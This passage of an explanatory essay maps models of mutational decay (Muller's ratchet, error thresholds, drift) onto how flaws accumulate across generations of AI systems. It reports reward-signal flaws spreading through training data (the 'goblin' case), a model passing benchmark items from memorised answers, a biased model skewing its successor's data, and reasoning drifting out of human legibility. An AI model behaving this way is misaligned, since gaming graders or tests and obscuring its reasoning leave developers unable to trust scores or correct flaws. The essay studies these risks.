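At balance, the mean number of flaws is about θ = U/(s + c). With U = 0.1, s = 0.03 and c = 0.0001, compensation only lowers the mean from 3.33 to 3.32. It matters much more in a finite population. Without compensation, a population that has lost its flawless class can settle into an equally stable balance with one more flaw on average, and this can happen repeatedly. Compensation leaves only one balance, and a population that has accumulated more flaws than that tends to return to it.

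An individual with k flaws has k chances of losing one, so reversals become more frequent as the ratchet turns. Haigh had considered reversals in 1978 but judged them too rare to matter.

A rough calculation shows when compensation would balance the ratchet. In the population of 10,000 with U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the fittest class has about 67 members and is lost every 360 to 500 generations. Each loss is one click of the ratchet. If each member has k flaws and c is 0.0001, the class produces 67 × k × 0.0001 improved offspring per generation, each with a 2s, or 4%, chance of founding a lasting new class. Gains then match losses when k is between about 7 and 10, when the fittest individuals have lost less than a fifth of their fitness. Without compensation, the same population would go through about 110 clicks and then start to shrink. To stop the ratchet before then, c must be at least about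 one in 100,000.

RNA viruses can meet this requirement. They make about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 letters copied, so with nine possible compensating changes per flaw, c would be between about 0.00003 and 0.0003. An organism with the same U, s and N but one error per billion letters would have a c thousands of times too small. Chao argued in 1990, after his experiment with φ6, that back mutations could hardly stop the ratchet even in RNA viruses. But Pfaffelhuber and colleagues simulated the ratchet with values typical of these viruses and found that it stopped as long as selection was strong enough. They also cite Loewe's conclusion that compensatory mutations are too rare to save human mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, which have their own small genome.

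Stopping the ratchet does not return a population to its starting state. In simulations with s = 0.03 and c = 0.0001, a population of 10,000 stayed near the predicted 3.3 flaws, but a population of 1,000 ended up with many more. In the smaller population, the ratchet would otherwise have clicked about every 175 generations.

### How few improvements are enough

Beneficial mutations can offset the ratchet even when they are unrelated to earlier flaws. In *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet*, Goyal, Balick and colleagues (2011) calculated what share of mutations must be beneficial for a population without recombination to hold its fitness steady. In their model, every mutation raises or lowers fitness by the same amount s. They found this share by equating the rate at which chance empties the fittest class with the rate at which beneficial mutations establish a fitter one.

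The required share of beneficial mutations is small because selection acts so differently on harmful and beneficial mutations. In the population of 10,000 from the previous example, about 1,000 harmful mutations arise per generation, so several hundred thousand arise for every click of the ratchet. A beneficial mutation founds a fitter class if it arises in the fittest class, which is about one individual in 150, and then survives, which has a 4% chance. About one in 3,700 does both. The population holds steady if one fitter class forms per click, which by this reckoning requires about 1% of its mutations to be beneficial.

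Goyal and colleagues calculate that 2% of mutations must be beneficial to offset the ratchet in a population with an Ns of about 1,000 and a U/s of about 8, where the ratchet alone would run very fast. Where the ratchet is slow, the required share falls exponentially as n0·s grows. With very weak selection or a very high mutation rate, it approaches one half, which corresponds to a genome so degraded that a random change is as likely to help as to harm.

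Such a balance is stable because fitness tends to return to it. When a population is badly adapted, many changes would improve it, so beneficial mutations exceed the required share and fitness rises. When it is very well adapted, almost every change does harm, so fitness falls until improvements become common enough again. Both kinds of mutation continue to fix at the balance point, so an observer who counted only the harmful ones would find them accumulating even though fitness was not changing.

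When the ratchet is fast, the share of mutations that must be beneficial to maintain a balance depends only weakly on population size, so the balance can persist even if the population shrinks as its fitness falls. This weakens the case for mutational meltdown, but the argument requires the supply of beneficial mutations to grow as fitness declines. The model also gives all mutations the same effect, and Goyal and colleagues call extending it to mutations of different effects an important task for future work.

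### Virus populations that stopped declining

The best evidence for such a balance comes from the virus φX174. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) propagated it through repeated bottlenecks of 3, 10, 30 or 100 individuals, starting some populations from a well-adapted ancestor and others from ancestors they had deliberately degraded. Before each transfer, they treated the viruses with a chemical that caused mostly one type of mutation, which made exact reversals rare.

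After 90 transfers, all six populations that started from the fit ancestor at bottlenecks of 3 and 10 had lost fitness. Of the four that started from degraded ancestors at the same bottlenecks, one had gained fitness, two had barely changed and one had declined slightly. Populations with the same bottleneck moved towards similar fitness from different starting points. At bottlenecks of 30 and 100, five of six populations ended up fitter than the fit ancestor. The team then propagated three copies of the fittest population at a bottleneck of 250 for another 275 generations, and none changed significantly.

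The decline in the small populations could have stopped because harmful mutations became more damaging as fitness fell, so that selection removed them more efficiently, or because beneficial mutations became more common. To find out which, Silander and colleagues took three fit populations and three that were about 300 times less fit. They compared 50 parents from each with 50 randomly chosen offspring after one round of mutation.

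They estimated that none of the mutations in the fit populations were beneficial, compared with 16% in the unfit ones. Mutations had somewhat larger effects on average in the unfit populations, but the difference was not significant. Separate simulations indicated that a population with a bottleneck of three would need about 18% beneficial mutations to keep its fitness steady, which is close to the estimated 16%. The evidence for any beneficial mutations was weak in one of the three unfit populations when it was analyzed alone.

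This supports the view that compensation does the most to slow decay, at least in a small genome under heavy mutation. Silander and colleagues also found that each flaw seems to have more compensating options as fitness falls, so a constant c probably understates compensation in badly degraded genomes. For bottlenecks of 100 to 200, the theory of Goyal and colleagues requires 2% to 0.2% of mutations to be beneficial, which they consider consistent with the experiment. The theory does not yet cover the smallest populations, where the decline was steepest.

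### When each flaw does more harm than the last

With synergistic epistasis, the ratchet can slow down without any beneficial mutations. Kondrashov found in simulations in 1994 that sufficiently strong synergy effectively stops it. Jain (2008), in *Loss of least-loaded class in asexual populations due to drift and epistasis*, showed mathematically that any degree of synergy is enough if all mutations are alike. Her model gives an individual with k flaws a fitness of

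(1 − s)^(k^α)

When α = 1, the effects multiply independently, as in the ordinary ratchet. When α = 2, the first flaw reduces fitness by about s, the second by about 3s and the thirteenth by about 25s. In one simulation with 256 individuals, U = 0.25 and s = 0.005, the thirteenth flaw reduced fitness by about 12%.

The more each flaw reduces fitness, the larger the fittest class. In this example, the flawless class has an expected size of only about 0.002 individuals, so the population loses it almost at once. After 13 clicks, the expected size of the fittest class is about 40. In the run that Jain describes, the class with 12 flaws remained the fittest for about 940 generations and the class with 13 for about 3,100. With 13 flaws, even the fittest individuals had only about 43% of the original fitness. The ratchet's average speed falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so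 it never quite stops.

Butcher objected in 1995 that this protection depends on all mutations having the same effect. If their effects vary, synergy helps selection remove larger flaws efficiently, but very mild ones continue to accumulate. Suppose a flaw initially reduced fitness by a thousandth as much as those in the simulation. Even if synergy made it 25 times as harmful, its Ns in a population of 256 would be only about 0.03, and it would spread almost like a neutral mutation. Baake and Gabriel report that without epistasis, variation in effects greatly prolongs a population's survival, although the ratchet keeps turning.

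Butcher's objection is serious because real mutations vary enormously in their effects. Jain also acknowledges that experiments have found no general support for synergy, and the φX174 populations stopped declining with no significant sign of it.

### Hitchhiking

In a lineage without recombination, beneficial mutations can also spread harmful ones, a process called *hitchhiking*. If a mutation that raises fitness by 5% arises in a genome with three flaws that its competitors lack, each of which lowers fitness by 1%, that genome is still 1.9% fitter than the rest and can take over the population. In a population of 10,000, each flaw has an Ns of 100 and would never have spread to the whole population alone. After the takeover, fitness has risen by 1.9% instead of 5%, and every individual has the three flaws. Anyone who tracks only the population's fitness sees an improvement. With recombination,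 the beneficial mutation could have moved into genomes without the flaws.

The simulations in *From Bad to Good* show that populations can gain fitness while accumulating many harmful mutations. The populations consisted of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 76 letters long, whose fitness depended on how closely they folded into a target shape. In the ancestral lines of the final populations, mutations that were harmful when they arose were nearly as common as beneficial ones. Raising U from 0.01 to 0.32 increased both the number of harmful mutations and the fitness the populations reached, but at U = 0.95 fitness crashed.

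Hitchhiking and drift explained only part of this. More than half of the initially harmful mutations that fixed had become beneficial before they did so, because a later mutation in the same molecule changed their effect. To identify these reversals, the simulation restored the original letter in each descendant, kept all its other mutations, and compared the two fitnesses. A mutation that was harmful when it arose may therefore not be a flaw later. Reversals may be less common in other genomes, since the letters of a short folded molecule depend strongly on one another.

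Hitchhiking flaws are even harder to notice if they damage functions that the organism does not currently need, because they don't reduce fitness until conditions change. In Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, populations of *E. coli* were still gaining fitness after tens of thousands of generations. Goyal and colleagues calculate that these populations would avoid decline even if far fewer than one in ten billion mutations were beneficial, so their theory predicts continued improvement. But Couce and colleagues reported in 2017 that the genomes of populations that had become mutators were decaying while fitness rose.

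Mutators can themselves hitchhike on the improvements they cause, as Wei and colleagues suggested for some of their *E. coli* cultures.

### When more mutation ends adaptation

Progress can hide decay only while selection finds improvements faster than mutation does harm. Gerrish, Colato and Sniegowski (2012), in *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection*, worked out when this stops being true, even with an endless supply of beneficial mutations. Multiplying the ratchet's rate of accumulation, U − sV, by the cost s of each flaw shows that mean fitness changes by s²V − Us per generation, where V is again the variance in the number of flaws. The first term is the variance in fitness, and the second is the harm from new mutations. Their general condition covers mutations of any size. Fitness falls when

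U × (average harm per mutation) > variance in fitness

With U = 0.1 and an average harm of 2% per mutation, counting beneficial mutations as negative harm, mutation reduces fitness by 0.2% per generation. Selection can offset this only if the variance in fitness is at least 0.002, which is a standard deviation of about 4.5%.

A higher mutation rate raises both sides of the inequality. The harm rises immediately, and the variance that selection acts on builds up later. At low mutation rates, an increase can therefore speed up adaptation. But a finite population can hold only a limited amount of variation. In one simulation, Gerrish and colleagues measured the variance every 100 generations and each time set the mutation rate so that the harm exceeded the variance by 10%. The mutation rate needed to keep fitness falling rose for a long time, then levelled off when the variance seemed to reach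 its maximum.

A second condition is that an improved type must grow faster than it loses offspring to new harmful mutations. If its log fitness exceeds the rest of the population's by a, the type multiplies by e^a per generation, but only a share e^(−U) of its offspring have no new harmful mutation. If U is larger than a, the type eventually disappears. At U = 0.1, a mutation with a 5% benefit is eventually lost if it arises in an average individual, but it can spread if it arises in the fittest class, which already has an advantage of about 10% over the average. As U rises and the fittest class shrinks, fewer improvements arise where they can survive. Gerrish and colleagues show that this condition is Eigen's error threshold in another form.

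They were thinking of lethal mutagenesis, and they tested the conditions in simulations, not on living populations. They also point out that a population can cross the first threshold without any change in its mutation rate. In a constant environment, improvements become rarer as the population adapts, and the variance in fitness can fall too. Fitness can then decline at the same mutation rate that had long allowed it to rise.

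## What AI systems pass to successors and how new flaws enter

An AI system's successor receives program code, training data and automated graders, and sometimes the system's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. No single part corresponds to the genome in models of mutational decay. The parts reach the successor in different ways, so a condition of the biological models can hold for one part and fail for another.

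### Genome, copy and mutation

| Part | How the successor gets it | How a new flaw enters |
|---|---|---|
| Code that trains, tests and runs models | Exact copy, then edits | A faulty edit gets through review |
| Saved weights | Exact copy, then further training | The further training has a side effect |
| Training data that a model writes or selects | Remade with the old model's help | The old model's errors and habits shape the texts |
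| Graders, which score answers during training | Remade with the old model's help | A grader rewards the wrong thing |
| Research choices | Remade with the old model's help | The old model recommends a change that does hidden harm |
| Starting weights of a new base model | Made afresh from random numbers | The old model contributes nothing |
| New human-written data | Made afresh | People make mistakes in writing or collecting it |

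Copying a computer file almost never introduces an error. Flaws enter when a person or a model edits the copy or rebuilds part of it. U therefore depends on how much editing and rebuilding goes into a generation, and hardly at all on how much the generation inherits. In Eigen's model, by contrast, the number of errors grows with the length of the genome.

Engineers and coding agents change AI systems because they expect an improvement, and they usually test the change, whereas biological mutations arise whether or not they help. Beneficial changes are therefore common in AI development, but Haigh's model of the ratchet leaves out beneficial mutations. Many harmful changes are probably side effects of useful ones, which makes them more like hitchhiking mutations than copying errors.

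### What passes on as one block

Muller's ratchet requires offspring to inherit the whole genome from one parent. Weights meet this condition when developers *fine-tune* a model, meaning they train an existing model further for a particular purpose. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a family tree of such models, in which the root is a base model trained from scratch and every other model starts from the weights of exactly one parent. A fault in the weights is usually spread over many numbers, so developers cannot simply cut it out and keep the rest.

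These family trees can be large. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. One family, descended from an IBM language model, had 147 members over five generations. The researchers treated the text that describes each model, such as its licence, languages and task, as the model's DNA. On average, siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random changes would produce the opposite, because two steps separate siblings and only one separates a parent from its child. Children of the same parent therefore tend to change in the same direction. The study compared descriptions, not weights, so it cannot show whether flaws in behaviour follow the same pattern.

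Developers keep code under version control, which records each edit separately, so they can undo one and keep the others. They can also delete individual texts from a dataset. Both methods can separate a flaw from the improvements that came with it, much as recombination separates genes. The ratchet's condition, that everything is inherited as one block, therefore holds fully only for a chain of models that each start from the previous one's weights. A laboratory ends that chain when it trains a new base model from random weights.

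Flaws can still reach the new model through data and graders. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and later models used it even more. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this signal scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

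The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. Some of the model's outputs then became training data, and OpenAI found many texts with creature words in the data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more often than GPT-5.4.

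The grader gave higher scores to answers with goblins, so selection spread this flaw. In population genetics terms, the flaw was not deleterious. None of the three models of decay describes such a flaw, because all of them assume that selection either removes a flaw or is too weak to remove it.

### How many flaws AI-written code brings in

No one has measured U for a lineage of AI systems. Mutation-accumulation experiments need many parallel lines, but an AI laboratory has only one or a few lineages, and outsiders rarely see its code or failed tests. The nearest substitute is research on software written with AI help, but this research covers only code, mostly from projects that do not develop AI.

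Tests catch some errors before they reach the next version. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote entirely, tests included. Complete session records were available for 105 occasions on which Claude generated code. On 15 of these (14.3%), the tests caught a real error before the code was committed (saved to the project's history). Four of the errors were in the program itself, eight were in the tests, and three arose because Claude had not updated a test after a correct change. Testing before a commit is equivalent to the proofreading that corrects errors while a cell copies its DNA. The study's figure does not show how many errors the tests missed.

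The best evidence on how long flaws in AI-written code last comes from Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected 302,579 commits by AI coding tools from 6,299 public projects, ran automated checks on the code before and after each commit, and looked for each new problem in the latest version of the project. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the problems they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. Problems older than nine months had survived about as often as those younger than three months, which suggests that developers who fix a problem mostly do so early.

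What counts as a flaw makes an enormous difference to the result. Some 89.3% of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain but rarely make it fail. Another 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were security problems. If all types survive equally often, 1,000 commits leave behind roughly the following:

| What counts as one flaw | Lasting flaws per 1,000 commits |
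|---|---|
| Any problem, including code smells | 350 |
| A correctness or security problem | 39 |
| A commit with at least one correctness problem | 1.2 |

The last figure is so low because the correctness problems were concentrated in 1,650 commits, with an average of about 18 in each. A generation of AI that involved 1,000 commits could therefore have a U of about 1 or of several hundred, depending on the definition. Both estimates could be too high, because U counts only changes that lower fitness and many of the problems would have no effect on the model that the code trains. About 14% of the problems in a sample that Liu and colleagues checked by hand also turned out not to be real. But the estimates could also be too low, because the checks detect only certain patterns and would miss an error such as a program that trains a model towards the wrong goal.

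AI tools do not seem to introduce more flaws per change than people do. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reversed commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32% less often than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes later led to bugs slightly less often than people's. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), the share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9% after projects adopted AI, but there was no reliable jump after allowing for differences between projects, and no sign of a broad decline in quality. These comparisons are evidence about whether AI raises U, but they do not give its size, because a successor also inherits the flaws that people introduce.

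The number of changes matters as much as their quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The measure was the *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones declined slightly.

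Because the company also had more active developers, its total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. If the same share of changes is flawed, about three times as many flaws enter every month. The effect on U depends on whether generations get shorter. If AI only lets a laboratory do the same work in a third of the time, each generation contains as many changes as before and U stays the same. If generations keep their length and contain three times as many changes, U triples.

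A flat rate of reversals is also weak evidence about lasting flaws, because reversed changes do not last. Reversals depend on someone noticing a problem, and people were looking less closely. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviews rose from 19% to 84%. He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss some defects and maintenance problems.

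*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI research projects, people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight or otherwise adjusted for who the contributors were, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people.

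### Agents that extend their own code

Small flaws can also build on one another. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 programming problems with a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent received a new specification and the code it had written so far, but no record of its earlier reasoning. One problem began with a tool that searches Python files and later required support for five more programming languages. An agent that had written rules for Python into every part of its first version then had to rewrite much of it.

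No agent solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best agent passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. The study also measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already very complex, and *verbosity*, the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated. Erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion rose by about 2.6 percentage points per stage, five times the median rise between sampled commits in 473 projects that people had worked on.

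The design resembles a mutation-accumulation experiment because every version, however bad, becomes the parent of the next. A development team could reject or rewrite a bad version, so its code may not decay this fast. The benchmark also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

Instructions to avoid redundant code gave the agents a much better start but stopped the decline in only one of the models tested. In terms of Muller's ratchet, the instructions improved the founder but left the rate at which flaws accumulate about the same.

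### How many candidates a clean successor takes

Suppose lasting flaws arise independently in each candidate for the next generation, with an average of U per candidate. A share e^(−U) of the candidates then has no new flaws, so a developer with perfect tests needs on average e^U candidates for each clean one. A developer who doesn't know U can use this relation to estimate how large U could be before testing no longer keeps the lineage free of new flaws.

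| U | Clean candidates | Candidates per clean one | Candidates for a 95% chance of a clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 | 7 |
| 3 | 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 22,000 | 66,000 |

With K candidates per generation, the expected number of clean ones is K e^(−U). The lineage can stay clean as long as this number is comfortably above 1. The same condition applies to the survival of a virus, with the number of offspring in place of K. With ten candidates, U can be at most about 2.3, and each tenfold increase in K raises that limit by only another 2.3.

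Beyond that limit, even perfect testing only slows the accumulation. If U is 10 and a developer chooses the best of 20 candidates, that candidate has between four and five new flaws on average. Unless someone repairs them, its successors start with those flaws and gain more.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because candidates are rarely independent. Those that share code and training data also share any flaws in that code and data, and producing more candidates does not help against a flaw they all have.

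The error-threshold model is too pessimistic in another respect, because a developer need not judge a whole generation at once. Suppose that U, the average number of new flaws per generation, is 3 and that the flaws arise in 1,000 separate edits. Each edit then has a 0.3% chance of being flawed, and a developer with a perfect test for single edits would reject about three and redo them. That takes far less work than building about 20 complete systems to get one without new flaws. The threshold therefore matters mainly for flaws that appear only in the finished system, because parts interact badly or training has produced unwanted behavior.

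### Training on the output of earlier models

Experiments on *model collapse* come closest to a direct test of decay over many generations. In the best-known ones, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive models, each on the output of the one before, and found that quality fell from generation to generation. Rare content disappeared first because a model produces mostly typical examples, and the next model learns from those.

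*Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (2026), a blog post, illustrates this with a simulation. It draws 60 numbers from a bell curve, estimates the curve's mean and variance from them, draws 60 new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeats this 40 times. On average, the variance shrinks by 1/60 of its value each generation, so about half is gone after 40. Genetic drift reduces the variation in a haploid population of 60 at the same rate. In both cases, each generation is a finite random sample of the one before.

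If a tenth of the numbers in each generation come from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 92% of its true value. The original data have the same effect as a few immigrants from a large, varied population joining a small one each generation.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers add each model's output to the original data instead of replacing the data with it. For an example of replacement, suppose each generation estimates the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 from 100 new numbers, which replace the old ones. Each generation then adds an independent error of about 0.1 to the errors it inherited. After t generations the typical error is √t/10, which reaches 1 after 100 generations and keeps growing.

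If the numbers accumulate, the batch in generation t makes up only 1/t of the data, so its error counts for only 1/t as much. The squared errors then add up to

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) / 100

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65, so the typical error stays at or below 0.13 in every generation, compared with 0.1 in the first, which was trained on real data alone.

The rise from 0.1 to 0.13 counts as collapse under the strictest definition in use, which includes any loss of accuracy compared with training on real data alone, but not under a definition that requires errors to grow without limit. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) distinguishes several such definitions, including ones under which a model collapses if it loses rare cases, blends distinct kinds of data together, invents content that the real data do not support, or gains accuracy from additional data more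 slowly than before. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists eight definitions from that paper without choosing one.

*Model non-collapse* (2025) also finds no consensus on the definition of model collapse. It analyses how well the probabilities of a set of distinct outcomes can be estimated from a mixture of real and generated samples. If the chance of drawing a real sample in each batch never falls towards zero, collapse is avoidable under every accepted definition. If generated samples eventually crowd out the real ones, the relation between the amount of data and accuracy changes, which counts as collapse under at least one definition.

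Model collapse is more similar to genetic drift than to Eigen's error threshold. Both collapse and the threshold involve repeated imperfect copying that destroys information, and in both a condition on the whole process decides whether the loss continues. But the threshold arises from competition, when mutants as a group outgrow the best type, and the collapse experiments have a single line of models with no competition. They also have no critical error rate. When generated data replace real data, information disappears at any error rate, only more slowly in larger samples. Keeping the original data can stop the loss. An error threshold also requires that no stored copy of the best type returns, and a developer who keeps the original data violates this condition in every generation.

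The blog post lists two sources of error besides finite samples: a model may be unable to represent all of the data, and training may not find the best fit. Larger samples do not remove these errors. The experiments also leave out most of what developers do to correct their models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists human filtering of the generated data as future work.

### Improvement through data and through algorithms

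Quintin Pope, who set out the research agenda *Supervising AIs improving AIs* in 2023, argues that some ways of improving a successor are riskier than others. AI systems can improve the successor's training data, by writing, rewriting or selecting texts, or its algorithms, such as the architecture or the procedure that adjusts the weights. Pope tentatively considers improving the data riskier, for three reasons.

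He argues, first, that a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. Changing the architecture may affect how fast a model learns, but is unlikely to make it more hostile or biased. Second, when he wrote, AI systems were already good at simple work on data but still far from human level at AI research. Third, a better algorithm is unlikely to disable the methods developers use to make models behave well. A model with a new architecture could probably still learn from human feedback, perhaps after some annoying adjustments.

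The second reason is much weaker now that AI leads a substantial share of research work at some laboratories, and it only ever addressed which problem would come first, not which is worse. The third is a prediction that Pope wanted researchers to test experimentally. The first is the strongest, and the goblin case supports it, because the habit reached GPT-5.5 at least partly through texts in its training data. The case also shows that the two categories overlap, since the flaw began in a reward signal, which belongs to the training procedure, and then spread through data.

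Flaws in data can also reinforce themselves. In Pope's example, a model with a slight bias against one group of people removes "factually implausible" texts from its successor's training data. It removes slightly too many favourable texts about the group and keeps slightly too many hostile ones. The successor is more biased and filters more one-sidedly. If each round multiplied the bias by 1.2, it would grow tenfold in 13 rounds.

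Self-reinforcing flaws differ from ordinary mutations, because a harmful mutation does not make further mutations of the same kind more likely. The closest biological parallel is a mutator, but it makes mutations of every kind more common. U alone cannot describe a self-reinforcing flaw, because a single small bias would be enough to start one, and the outcome would depend on whether each round amplifies or dampens that bias.

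Repeated training on a model's own data might also change what its words mean, which Pope calls *semantic drift*. People can control language models through language because the models learned from human texts how instructions relate to actions. Pope sees an early sign of drift in models that were rewarded for correct answers in mathematics, whose final answers became more accurate while their written reasoning contained more mistakes. If this continued over many generations, people would find it harder to understand why a model acts as it does and to give it useful feedback. Semantic drift would also make the model's explanations less reliable as evidence of what had gone wrong, whereas a faulty code edit leaves a record that a reviewer can read.

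## How small a flaw testing can remove

The estimate that a developer needs e^U candidates for each clean one assumed perfect tests. Real tests have a limited number of questions, and a model gets some of them right or wrong by luck. A worse candidate therefore sometimes scores higher than a better one, and the developer keeps it. Selection in AI development is the choice of which candidate to keep, so luck in the scores acts like genetic drift in a population.

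### Test noise as drift

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each item on a 500-item test. Its score then varies from run to run with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. If the developer tests an old and a new version independently, both scores vary, so the difference between them has a standard error of 2.5 points.

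Suppose the developer keeps a change whenever the new version scores higher. Ignoring ties, half of the changes that have no effect will be kept, along with about 35% of those that lower the true score by one point and about 2% of those that lower it by five points.

A larger test reduces the noise, and so does a *paired* test, in which both versions attempt the same items. Only the items on which their results differ then affect the comparison. If q is the share of such items and n is the total number of items, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/n). If each version fails a fifth of the items independently of the other, q is 0.32. If the versions agree on 94% of the items, q is 0.06 and the standard error on 500 items falls to 1.1 points.

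| True cost of the change | 500 items, independent | 500 items, paired | 5,000 items, independent | 5,000 items, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 points | 48% | 46% | 45% | 39% |
| 1 point | 35% | 18% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 2 points | 21% | 3% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 points | 2% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The percentages are the chances that the developer keeps the change. Even the best of these tests barely slows the accumulation of flaws that lower the score by a tenth of a point. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so catching flaws a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many items.

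Kimura's fixation formula gives a harmful mutation's chance of spreading relative to a neutral one. The same comparison for a test, with the standard error of the difference in place of 1/N, gives surprisingly similar numbers:

| Size of the flaw, in standard errors or in units of 1/N | Kept by the developer, relative to a harmless change | Fixed by drift, relative to a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
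| 0.1 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 58% |
| 1 | 32% | 31% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| 5 | Under 0.0001% | 0.05% |

If one point of score counts as 1% of fitness, the 500-item test with independent runs separates good changes from bad ones about as well as selection does in a population of 40. A paired test would need about six million items to match selection in a population of 10,000.

The most damaging size of flaw is also nearly the same, at about 0.8/N in Kimura's formula and about 0.75 standard errors, or 1.9 points, here. If a developer tests ten changes that each have a 1.9-point flaw, on average about two pass and the lineage loses 4.3 points. It loses only 1.2 points if each flaw is five points, and 0.5 if each is 0.1 points.

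A stricter rule would stop more flaws but also more improvements. If the developer keeps only changes that score at least five points higher, a change that lowers the true score by one point passes less than 1% of the time. A change that raises it by one point passes only about 6% of the time, so the lineage hardly improves except by large steps. Under the simple rule, the one-point improvement passes 65% of the time, and the lineage gains as long as one-point flaws are less than about 1.9 times as common as one-point improvements.

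Noise also makes selection among many candidates less effective. If candidates average ten new flaws each, a developer who picks the best of 20 using perfect tests gets one with four or five flaws. With the 500-item test, the chosen candidate has about six if each flaw lowers the score by half a point, and about nine if each lowers it by a tenth of a point.

### What to count as N

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering tasks at any given moment in August 2026. Agents that run on the same model share its weights and every flaw in them, much as the cells of one body share a genome, and they leave no descendants. The next generation descends from the designs that the developer continues, so the relevant population size is the number of independent candidates and independent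 developers rather than the number of agents.

For finished models, that count is very small. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models, one after another, between July and October 2026. If each was meant to improve on the last, they were successive generations, and N for complete models was close to one. Developers compare many more candidates at smaller scales, such as single code edits and short trial runs, but each edit is usually compared only with the version without it. Across the industry, N is the number of companies with their own lineages. These lineages are not fully independent, because companies learn from each other's published methods and train on much of the same public text.

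In biology, the population size N determines both how strongly chance acts and how many individuals can carry the best genome. In AI development, the strength of chance depends on the number of test items, while the number of possible carriers is the number of candidates. A developer with only two candidates can measure the difference between them with a standard error of 0.35 points on the paired 5,000-item test, which corresponds to an N of about 290. But if both candidates have the same flaw, choosing between them cannot remove it.

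Using a single value of N in the formulas for Muller's ratchet would therefore be misleading. With N = 3 and U/s = 1, the expected size of the fittest class is 1.1, which implies a very fast ratchet. But in Haigh's model, the best of three individuals leaves no offspring up to 30% of the time because parents are drawn at random. A developer chooses the parent deliberately, and so loses the best candidate only by misjudging which one it is.

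### How good the tests are

The arithmetic above assumes that every item measures what it should. In 2026, audits of several well-known benchmarks found that many items did not.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a problem's description and must write a code change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 but later stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name, so correct solutions failed.

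That amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not already seen the answers could hardly score above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

A problem that every candidate fails shortens the test but does not distort the choice between candidates. Faulty problems do more harm when some candidates pass them because their training data contained the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-item test, about as much as the best score had gained in those six months. A developer choosing candidates by this score would have favoured those that had seen more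 of the answers.

The audit was also likely to miss tests so lax that wrong solutions pass, because its engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later retracted the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken.

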